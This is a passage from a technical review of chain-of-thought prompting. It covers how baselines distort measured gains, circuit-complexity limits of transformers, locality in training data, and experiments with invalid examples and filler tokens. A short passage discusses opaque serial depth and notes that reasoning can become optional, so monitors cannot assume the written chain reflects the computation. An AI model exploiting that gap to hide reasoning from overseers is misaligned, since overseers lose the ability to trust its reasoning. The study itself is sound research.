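| Test | *w* (%) | Requested (%) | Forced (%) | With steps (%) | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
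| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |

The assumptions suit this model unusually well, because the judge found reasoning in every long answer it checked from the model. They are only roughly true for the 29 open-weight models. About a third of those models' long answers in mathematics contained no reasoning step, and on MATH-500 their long answers were 9 points less accurate than chain of thought. Even so, the correction is useful for ranking them. Of the 406 possible pairs of models, 84 were ranked differently by the two baselines when comparing gains on MATH-500. Only 24 were ranked differently by the corrected gain and the requested baseline. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number from 83 to 48.

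The correction failed on HotpotQA because length doesn't indicate reasoning there. Many of the answers are long names, and only 20% of answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. A 64-token limit, which the researchers used for this benchmark's forced baseline, was no better. Few answers were that long, and the limit caught only 13% of those that contained reasoning. Chain of thought also made little difference on HotpotQA, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so tiny errors could change the order of two models.

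### Which models appear to gain most

Switching between the two baselines changed which of two models gained more in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500 they included 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines. Changing the prompt template under a single baseline had much less effect, since 92–96% of pairs kept the same order between any two templates.

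The six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, showed similar disagreement. Across the three main benchmarks, 9 of 45 comparisons between them changed order. Larger models didn't consistently reason more when asked for a bare answer. On GSM8K, *w* was 41% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 27% for one with 8 billion, but about 0% for the largest Mistral model.

The requested baseline also makes stronger models appear to benefit less. On MATH-500, each additional point of forced accuracy went with 1.07 more points of gain over the forced baseline, compared with 0.03 under the requested baseline. On GSM8K, gains rose with accuracy under the forced baseline and fell with it under the requested one, though neither trend was clearly different from zero. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant on all three benchmarks.

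Part of this pattern comes from the comparison itself. A model that reasons unasked gets a higher requested score, which makes it look more capable and also leaves less for chain of thought to add. Ariel and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring capability with an index built from many other benchmarks. Gains again rose less steeply with capability under the requested baseline, but in mathematics the difference could have been due to chance.

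Size is not the same as capability, and the choice of baseline had no consistent effect on whether gains rose with size. Among eight series of models that differed only in size, gains on MATH-500 rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline and four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, they rose in six series under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the measured effect of another technique. In five-shot prompting, the model sees five questions with their answers before the real question. On GSM8K, five examples without any working lowered requested accuracy by 5.67 points on average, but raised forced accuracy by 2.87. The examples almost stopped the models from reasoning, cutting *w* from 43.7% to 4.0%. An evaluator using the requested baseline might therefore conclude that solved examples make models worse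 at arithmetic, even though the examples helped slightly when the models couldn't reason anyway.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of examples raised requested accuracy by 21.7 points, mostly by teaching models to put the answer in a box. When the researchers also credited correct answers outside the box, the improvement was 1.4 points.

### Conflicting reports about who benefits

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chain of thought helped large models and hurt most small ones. In 2025, Lennart Meincke and three colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompts were becoming less valuable. According to Ariel and colleagues, the report found that the prompts mainly helped models that don't reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller, and made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models.

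The baselines make these results easier to reconcile. Meincke and colleagues asked some models for the answer alone and also posed questions with no instruction, but models were free to reason in either case. Models that already reasoned had little to gain from a prompt to do so. The report is therefore good evidence that adding the prompt has become less useful, but weak evidence that reasoning itself has. Ariel and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of the results, but they did not test it by repeating the experiment on the same models and questions with a baseline that prevented reasoning.

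Wei and colleagues didn't constrain their direct answers either, but this probably mattered less, because older models were less likely to reason unprompted and the baseline prompts contained examples with answers alone. Examples of that kind cut *w* to 4% on GSM8K in the later experiment. Their claim about small models has held up less well. For every combination of benchmark and baseline, chain of thought lowered the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of the eight series of models.

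*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic. This conclusion doesn't depend on the baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues found that symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks under the requested baseline and 18.2 points more under the forced one.

### Is a forced answer a fair test?

People rarely write the beginning of a model's reply and then cut it off. If this unusual format confuses the model, its accuracy when forced to answer without reasoning will be too low, and the gain from reasoning will look too large.

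If forcing did harm, the answers that models chose to keep short should be more accurate than forced answers to the same questions. In the median model, the short answers were instead 0.1 points less accurate on MATH-500 and 3.4 points less accurate on GSM8K. This check provides little evidence about models that almost always answer at length.

Lei and colleagues also forced models to answer immediately by starting the reply with "The answer is" and an open box. They let the model continue writing but scored only what it put in that box. They report that average accuracy on yes-or-no questions across four models was 9.2 points lower than with reasoning simply switched off. This figure overstates the harm, because the forced test had a larger share of harder questions than the full test that two of the Qwen models had taken. With the same mix of questions, each of the three Qwen models lost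 about half a point or less.

Most of the loss came from the fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which left the box empty, unclosed or otherwise unreadable in about 28% of its yes-or-no answers. In one case it left the box empty and then wrote "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state, not a territory". The scorer gave it no credit, even though it had answered the question outside the box.

On open-ended mathematics, average accuracy fell by 51 points. The small loss on yes-or-no questions suggests that starting the reply did little harm by itself to the Qwen models' accuracy, and that their mathematics scores fell mainly because they had no room to write out their working.

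Formatting can produce a large illusory gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, a newer DeepSeek model appeared to gain 69.1 points over its forced answers when Ariel and colleagues accepted only the required format, but 26.4 points when they also accepted correct answers in other formats. Formatting doesn't explain why model rankings differ between the baselines, though. The rankings still differed on 21% of model pairs when the researchers restricted forced answers to the available options.

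Forcing an answer by beginning the model's reply can also raise accuracy. One Qwen model, which rarely wrote long answers on MATH-500, scored 36.2% when asked for an answer and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply. The reason isn't clear, but forced accuracy evidently isn't always an underestimate.

The forced baseline may also understate how well a model can answer without writing out its steps, because it uses only one plain prompt. In the experiments in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and recent models did better when the prompt repeated the problem several times. Five solved examples also raised forced accuracy on GSM8K, as described above, but that gain of 2.87 points is small next to the median gain of 58.9 points from chain of thought over the same baseline.

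### Does the prompt help, or does the reasoning?

Someone deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to a prompt needs to know how the model would respond without it. If the model would reason anyway, the phrase may add nothing. Testing whether written reasoning itself improves answers requires comparing answers given with and without reasoning.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, addressed the first of these questions. They tested three models on GSM8K problems, first with no instruction and then with "Let's think step by step" added to the start of the model's reply. Accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, and from 88.6% to 90.9% for a Qwen model. For Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, it rose from 67.3% to 81.4%.

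Llama seems to have benefited more because it sometimes answered before reasoning. One problem is to find how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks, after some of one was spilled before mixing. Without the phrase, Llama began its reply with "16 liters", then worked out the correct figure of 15, but finally returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got 15. The phrase made less difference to a model that already reasoned first, but Mathstral's small gain doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary.

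Models could produce such reasoning without being prompted for it even before developers trained them heavily to do so. A model's software usually picks the most likely next token. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) explored the next most likely tokens instead and found that these often led to a chain of thought. This supports the cueing account of the prompt, since the model could already do the reasoning, but it leaves open why the reasoning helps.

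Worked examples can now lower a model's accuracy. When Pushkin and colleagues showed Mathstral solutions from the GSM8K training set, its accuracy was at most 74.2%, almost 10 points below its accuracy with no instruction. It reached 83.6% when the examples were its own solutions, so something about the dataset's solutions caused the drop, not the presence of examples. Pushkin and colleagues think imitating an unfamiliar style distracts the model from the problem.

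They also report a loss of about 5 points for the Qwen model, but in their results it scored 87.6% with one version of the prompt, only a point below its score with no instruction. Much of the difference depended on how they extracted the answers. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched for the dataset's answer marker and 86.9% when they used a second prompt to ask the model for its final number.

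The appropriate baseline therefore depends on how people will use the model. Ariel and colleagues consider a team that can use chain of thought with only a third of its models and wants to pick those that will gain most. If the team will ask the other models for bare answers but measures the gains against forced answers instead of requested ones, it loses 13.1 points of accuracy per chosen model on MATH-500. Using the corrected gain avoids most of this loss. The team can estimate *w* without knowing any correct answers, and in mathematics 50 questions gave almost the same ranking of models by *w* as the full test.

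## Problems that need intermediate steps

When models must answer without reasoning first, they lose far more accuracy on mathematics than on factual questions. One explanation is that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. Another is that all the facts needed to answer a question rarely appear together in its training data.

### A ball under one of three cups

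Suppose three cups stand in positions 1, 2 and 3, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, and finally 2 and 3. The task is to say where the ball ends up.

A model that writes the ball's position after each swap writes 2, 3, 3, 1, 1. Each number depends only on the previous number and the next swap, so the model can easily calculate it in one forward pass. A list ten times as long takes ten times as many passes, but the calculation in each pass stays just as small.

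A model that answers immediately has to work out the answer in one pass through its layers. It processes all the swaps in parallel, but each layer can use only what the layers below have produced. If it tracked the ball through one swap per layer, a model with 50 layers would get no further than the fiftieth swap. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

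In one faster method, a layer would combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, the next would combine the pairs into fours, and so on, so 1,000 swaps would take about ten layers. The number of layers needed still grows with the length of the list, but slowly.

With three cups, a model could solve the puzzle with a fixed number of layers. Swapping positions *a* and *b* moves a ball from position *x* to *a* + *b* − *x*, where a result of 0 counts as 3 and a result of 4 counts as 1. The final position is therefore an alternating sum of the swap totals and the starting position, here 5 − 4 + 3 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 1, adding or subtracting 3s if necessary. The model can add these terms all at once, without working out where the ball was after each swap. So the three-cup puzzle shows how written steps help, but it doesn't strictly require them. For five cups, nobody knows such a shortcut, and most computer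 scientists believe that none exists.

### The main theorems

Theorists model a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially in the input length. The gates can compute "and", "or", "not" and majority votes, which allow counting. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

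The class NC¹, which is thought to be larger, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the method of combining swaps in pairs. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Nobody has proved that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, so most of the theorems below about what transformers cannot do assume that it is.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to two tasks in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*: evaluating expressions such as 7 × (2 + 3), and solving systems of linear equations. To avoid rounding, they used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. They proved that for any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows polynomially with problem length, there is a length at which no such transformer can answer every problem directly. If the transformer writes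 out the steps, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, and its width doesn't need to grow with problem length.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a transformer can reproduce any circuit of *T* gates if it writes *T* steps. Each token records the output of one gate. In the next pass, attention retrieves the two values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the network combines them. The model therefore has its full depth available again for every token.

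How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared different numbers of steps for an input of *n* tokens:

| Written steps | Steps if *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Slightly more at best, with no known problem where it helps |
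| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as tracking five cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows rely on an idealised form of attention, in which each component attends equally to some tokens and ignores the others completely, and on a slightly unusual way of rescaling the numbers between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

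### From theorems to trained models

These theorems concern what a model could do with some choice of parameters. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that results about capacity don't establish what a trained model has learned, or that a model's design makes success impossible when it fails. The negative results also apply only beyond some length, which may be longer than any problem in a benchmark. Even beyond that length, a model that fails on some problems may still solve most of them. Feng and colleagues add that their work doesn't explain how a prompt leads a model to write steps.

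Experiments on small models fit the theory. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on a million examples of each of four tasks. Three-layer models trained on worked steps were almost perfectly accurate. Models trained only on answers mostly scored below 60%, even with up to five layers, and did worse as the problems got longer. The models that wrote steps also handled expressions a little longer than any in their training data, which suggests they had learned a method rather than memorised answers.

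But a model trained on worked steps sees correct intermediate results as well as answers, and that extra information could explain the difference. Li and colleagues therefore trained some models to give the running result at each position in the input. These models learned from the same intermediate results but couldn't read their own results back in. On rearrangements of five objects, accuracy without a chain of thought stayed around 20%, no better than guessing, while models that wrote the steps solved the task. On addition with wrap-around, which a circuit of fixed depth can do, shallow models trained on the intermediate results handled reasonably long inputs without a chain of thought.

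He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how much a model can compute in one pass. The task was to combine a sequence of moves drawn from a set of 60, where the order matters and no fixed-depth method works. When trained on every intermediate result, a two-layer model could follow about 8 moves in one pass, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. With written steps, the four-layer model handled all 128 moves in the longest sequences without error. When the researchers replaced those steps with text that didn't depend on them, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

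He and colleagues also proved that this has to happen on any sufficiently long task of this kind, however the developers trained the model. The proof bears on the dispute between the content and computation accounts. Extra passes make the longer calculation possible, but on these tasks they help only because each token carries a result into the next pass. Filler tokens fixed in advance carry no such result. They only give the model more text to process within a single pass, which allows more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

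Depth does not explain all the results of these experiments, however. The researchers also trained models to write only some of the running results, so that each step had to combine several moves. These models did no better than guessing, although four layers can combine about 30 moves in one pass. Training probably failed to find a solution that the layers could have computed. The same thing happened with another set of 60 moves, for which a fixed-depth method exists. Models without written steps learned the part of the answer that depends only on counting, guessed the rest, and got a quarter of the long sequences right.

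He and colleagues then gave Qwen3 models the first task in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without it, no model exceeded 3%. He and colleagues present this as confirming their theory, but without reasoning the models did equally badly on two similar puzzles that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. Their failure on as few as four rotations is therefore better evidence of what they had learned than of what one pass can do.

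### Facts that never appear together

A model may need to write an intermediate step even when a question involves only two facts, which depth can't explain. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name the capital and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages link France directly to the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections that are common in its training text instead of one that is rare. Training texts, like a person's experiences, cover small clusters of closely related things, a pattern the paper calls *locality*.

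In terms of probability, suppose that *A* affects *C* only through *B*. Then

*P*(*C* | *A*) = Σ *P*(*C* | *B*) *P*(*B* | *A*),

where the sum runs over the possible values of *B*.

For example, let *A* be the fact that a mountain hut stands on the north side of a ridge, *B* that it gets heavy snow, and *C* that it has a steep roof. Weather reports connect the north side with snow, and building guides connect snow with steep roofs, but no text mentions both the side of the ridge and the roof. Suppose that 90% of huts on the north side get heavy snow, and that 80% of huts with heavy snow and 10% of the others have steep roofs. Chaining the two connections gives

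0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A model that has never seen *A* and *C* together might ignore the side of the ridge. If half of all huts get heavy snow, its estimate would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

In a single chain of thought, the model writes either that the hut gets heavy snow or that it doesn't, and then estimates the chance of a steep roof as 0.8 or 0.1. Only the average over many chains approaches the full sum, 0.73. The calculation fails if *A* affects *C* other than through snow, for instance if huts on the north side are older and builders once preferred flat roofs.

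Prystawski and colleagues proved that chaining gives less biased estimates in a simple case, where variables form a line and the model sees only neighbouring pairs in training. In the proof, the model treats all values of a distant variable as equally likely, which would mean 0.5 in the example. In their experiments, models instead used how common each value was overall, which corresponds to 0.45. The researchers say their theory doesn't explain this.

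The researchers generated networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with random links between them, and chose ten that contained strong indirect connections. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each network. Each sample showed a cluster of nearby variables, and certain pairs never appeared in the same sample. The researchers then had the model estimate one member of such a pair from the other. They compared its direct estimates with estimates it made after filling in other variables, which they averaged over ten attempts.

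Estimates were much closer to the truth when the model first filled in the variables connecting the pair. The model did about as well when it chose the intermediate variables itself as when the researchers chose the ideal ones. Filling in the same number of irrelevant variables didn't help. That result favours the content account, since the irrelevant steps also gave the model more tokens to compute with.

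Two other controls changed the training data. In one, each sample contained a small cluster of variables that had little influence on each other. Reasoning then didn't help much, because the model hadn't learned any reliable connections to chain. In the other, each sample contained nearly all the variables, and free reasoning again had no real advantage over a direct estimate. Training on clusters of related variables was also more efficient. With reasoning, a model trained this way became accurate after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on all the variables, including the test pairs together, needed more than three times as much training to estimate those pairs equally well directly.

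For pairs that appeared together in training, the direct estimates were already almost perfect. Whether a question needs intermediate steps therefore depends on the model's training data as well as on the question.

These were tiny artificial worlds, and the researchers selected strong connections. Lombrozo treats locality as one of several likely reasons why step-by-step reasoning helps language models. The internal workings of larger models provide some evidence for this. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which Llama 2 models reliably recalled the connecting fact, such as a capital, but often failed to use it for the second step. In other experiments, a model identified the connecting fact only in layers above those that could have used it. Researchers corrected some of these errors by copying the late result back into an earlier layer, and writing the fact down has a similar effect.

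### Where the gains are

If steps help because they depend on one another, gains should be large in calculation and formal logic and small on tasks that mostly require recall. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* tested roughly this in 2024. It searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, which together gave 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points for manipulating symbols, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. Across all other categories, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

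They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. They also tested turning a problem into equations separately from solving the equations. Writing steps helped mainly with the solving, and a conventional program solved the equations better than the models did.

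*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) repeated the comparison with three newer models. The gains are averages across the models:

| Test | What it requires | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | +60.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +60.5 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | +3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | +1.4 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | +1.2 |

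The researchers had predicted that reasoning would make answers worse on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but it made little difference. The average change on HumanEval obscures large differences between the individual models, whose scores changed by −28.7, +9.1 and +23.2 points. Programming is a poor test of the theory in any case, because a program is a long answer. Even without reasoning first, a model runs a new forward pass for every token and can build later lines on earlier ones.

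The depth explanation predicts the contrast between mathematics and the knowledge tests, but the contrast doesn't prove that explanation. The 2026 study groups GSM8K and MATH with problems that no fixed-depth circuit can solve, but that classification applies to problems of unlimited length, and a school word problem has only a few steps. The tests also differ in answer format, since MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple choice and GSM8K requires the model to produce a number. Format probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the 2024 experiments also found no overall gain on MuSiQue, where models have to connect several facts and write a short answer.

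The MuSiQue result is a problem for the locality explanation, which seems to predict a gain there. One possible reason is that models can often answer such questions without connecting the facts. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models went straight from the subject of a question to its answer by a familiar association, without internally representing the fact in between. When researchers removed questions with such shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

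### Answering without written steps

Models have become much better at answering mathematics problems directly. He and colleagues tested four open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, after replacing their finished reasoning with filler. The models answered 13–33% of the problems correctly, and the largest did best. In the experiments with forced answers described earlier, the much newer Qwen4-Max correctly answered 83.9% of a sample from the same benchmark. The two tests used different prompts, and newer models may have seen more of these problems in training, but these factors are unlikely to explain all of the 50-point difference.

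In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the length of problem that models can solve without writing any working, which benchmark percentages don't show. The models had to answer a set of easy mathematics problems immediately. A model's *time horizon* is the time people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. For example, a model with a two-minute horizon would solve about half of the problems that take a person two minutes. Time is only a rough guide to the number of dependent steps, because a model may remember something that a person has to work out.

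A model's design also limits how many dependent calculations it can perform in sequence without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the longest such sequence. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits its length. Some newer designs feed a model's internal state back into it instead of converting it to a word first. According to He and colleagues, a model that uses a fixed number of these loops still has the limits of a single pass, but a number of loops that grows with the problem can serve the same purpose as written steps.

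As models get better at answering directly, fewer tasks need an explanation. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model with four layers needed written steps for a sequence of 50 moves, but a model with eight layers did not. More training can have the same effect without added depth. The models of Prystawski and colleagues needed no intermediate steps for variables they had seen together, and a model trained on more text will have seen more facts together. But Pan and colleagues cite a finding that the amount of training data needed to connect facts without written steps grows exponentially with the number of connections, although presenting easier examples first reduces that amount considerably.

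The gain from reasoning doesn't always shrink as models improve, because they may also get better at using written steps. Among the four open models, the larger ones solved more of MATH-500 without reasoning, but reasoning still raised the accuracy of each of them by 52 to 60 points. The gain has to shrink once accuracy with reasoning approaches 100%. Qwen4-Max gained far less than these models because it solved nearly every problem with written steps and most of them without. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that turning on the reasoning mode of Google's Gemma 4 made no difference on four tests of handling individual letters, which the model had almost mastered.

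On a fixed set of problems, written reasoning can go from necessary to optional while the model continues to produce it. The text may look much the same, but a monitor can no longer assume the model needed it to reach the answer. If the theorists' assumptions hold, long enough versions of problems such as the five cups will always exceed what a given transformer can do in one pass. Only testing can show whether the tasks people care about are that long, and the answer changes with each new model.

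## Explanations that are wrong, padded or meaningless

If a model uses the content of its explanation, damaging the explanation should make the answer worse. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by changing one property of an explanation, such as its logic, length or numbers, while keeping the rest the same, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

The result means different things depending on which explanation the researchers changed. Many early experiments altered the worked examples that come before the question. The model still wrote its own reasoning afterwards, so they mainly tested the cueing account. To compare the content and computation accounts, researchers have to alter the reasoning about the question itself.

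### Worked examples with bad logic

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote every worked example in a prompt so that the steps no longer justified the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one starts with the sister having 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 to 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

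They gave a version of GPT-3 these and other altered examples, followed by 800 GSM8K problems:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Reasoning in scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Reasoning about a different problem | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that examples with invalid reasoning preserved over 80% of the accuracy achieved with valid ones. But the model scored 15.4% without any reasoning, so it is fairer to compare gains. Valid examples raised accuracy by 33.1 points and invalid ones by 24.1, or 73% as much. Wang and colleagues also suggest that there is probably no systematic difference between the two prompts, but their results contradict this. Of the 196 problems the model solved with only one of the prompts, it solved 134 with valid examples and 62 with invalid ones, and chance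 would almost never produce such a split. Valid logic in the examples helps, but much less than keeping them relevant and in order.

When the model reached a correct answer after reading invalid examples, the steps it wrote were almost always valid. This is good evidence for the cueing account, because the examples seem to have shown the model what kind of text to write, and it could already do the arithmetic. It isn't evidence that the model's own steps had no effect on its answers, because those steps were valid.

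*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In one invalid example, "not not True" becomes "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. All the invalid examples still ended with the right answer, despite their faulty reasoning. On average, they did nearly as well as valid examples and better than examples with answers alone, although results varied greatly between tasks and the researchers could test only one model, OpenAI's Codex. The researchers also found mistakes in earlier researchers' prompts for at least three of the tasks. One prompt gave (−61) × (−3) as 123.

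The same thing happened with newer models. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid GSM8K examples, and GPT-4 still scored 89.5%, almost the same as with valid ones.

### When the examples define the task

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) tested a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 27.4% after normal worked examples. Replacing the numbers in the examples with Greek letters left accuracy at 25.7%, and using false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 left it at 24.4%. Deleting the words and keeping only the equations removed the whole gain. On other tasks, bad examples can lower accuracy a lot.

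They also asked the model whether sentences about sport were plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." Each normal example gives the player's sport, then the sport the action belongs to, then the answer, which is yes if the two match. Accuracy was 71.1% without reasoning and 93.7% with these examples. When the researchers put the wrong sport in the examples, accuracy fell to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

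The results probably differ because the model had learned arithmetic in training but relied on the examples to learn that it should compare two sports. False statements in the examples broke the link between the comparison and the answer. The cueing account fits this result, because an example that can switch a model to a good method can presumably also switch it to a bad one. So the content of worked examples can matter, despite the 2022 results on arithmetic.

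### Longer examples

In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy. When they lengthened worked examples with steps that reread the question, restated the situation or checked the answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.8% to 78.8%. Without examples, adding "you must think more steps" to the usual request for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.1% to 76.1%, but this made no difference on three of the other seven tests. Merging sentences in the examples, which was supposed to preserve the information, reduced accuracy to roughly the level without examples.

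This is weaker evidence for the computation account than it looks. Checking an answer is useful work, and longer examples also change the content of what the model writes, so the improvement may not come from length alone. Jin and colleagues also reported the result for the number of steps that worked best on each test, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

Jin and colleagues' evidence about accuracy is weaker still, because each "wrong" example contained only one mistake. In one, the equation 10 + 8 = 48 replaces 10 + 38 = 48, and the next sentence gives the correct sum. Such mistakes mostly did not hurt GPT-3.5's performance on arithmetic. But in puzzles about flipping coins, where each state depends on the one before, they say that one error often disrupted the entire chain of reasoning.

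### Dots in place of reasoning

A purer test of the computation account replaces the reasoning with filler, text with no content. Wei and colleagues tried dots in 2022 and found no benefit, and later tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had the same result. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) examined whether transformers can't use filler at all or just hadn't learned to.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a small, four-layer Llama model on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list such as 01, 10, 73, 27 and must determine whether it contains three items whose total in every column ends in 0. Here 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because both columns add up to 10. With dots between the list and the answer, the model learned to solve the puzzle perfectly. Without them, it failed on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps.

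The dots can help because the work divides into parts that the model can do in parallel. At each dot, the model can add one pair of items in one layer and, in the next layer, look for a third item that cancels the sum, without using the result from any other dot. Filler doesn't allow a longer sequence of dependent steps, as the previous section explained.

Training the model to use dots was difficult. It learned to do so only when its training data also included solutions listing the sum of every pair, a method that could run in parallel. It didn't learn to use dots from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning.

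Another approach builds the delay into training. *Think before you speak* (2023) describes inserting a special pause token at random places in the training text. The model learns to predict the ordinary words that follow the pauses, but not the pauses themselves. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this improved results on a range of tests when developers used pauses from the start of training, but gave mixed results when they added them only at a later stage.

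### Large models that use filler without training

Some recent models benefit from filler without having been trained to use it. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that connect three facts rose from 18% to 34% when the model counted to 300 before answering. They tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short problems. Each prompt included five solved examples with filler in them.

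| Task | Model | No filler (%) | Filler (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 | +18 |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1 | 24.1 | +3.0 |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3 | 35.6 | +8.3 |
| Recall a name and give its last letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 | +9 |
| Recall a name and give its last letter | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 | +6 |
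| Solve linked equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1 | 61.0 | +29.9 |
| Solve linked equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4 | 36.4 | +18.0 |

In the addition task, the model adds two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Dots, the alphabet and counting helped about equally as filler. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet. The effect isn't universal, since a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters improved by 4 points on the letter task and not at all on addition.

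Brauer and colleagues also looked at the models' internal states. In problems like the tungsten one, the first fact was most readable at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a problem wrong, its internal states usually still contained both facts but not the sum. To check that the model used these states, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored states at the dots from one question into the other. With 100 dots, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. More often the copying only made that answer more likely, so the dots held only part of the information.

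When the model solved the linked equations with written steps, each value appeared in its internal state just before the model wrote it. With dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but across more positions. Filler therefore seems to give the model more room for the calculation it would do anyway, which fits the theory that filler adds parallel computation.

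This is the best evidence for the computation account in ordinary trained models. The gains are real, but they came from problems with at most a few intermediate values, and accuracy on most of those problems was still far from perfect.

### Short and long answers with the same plan

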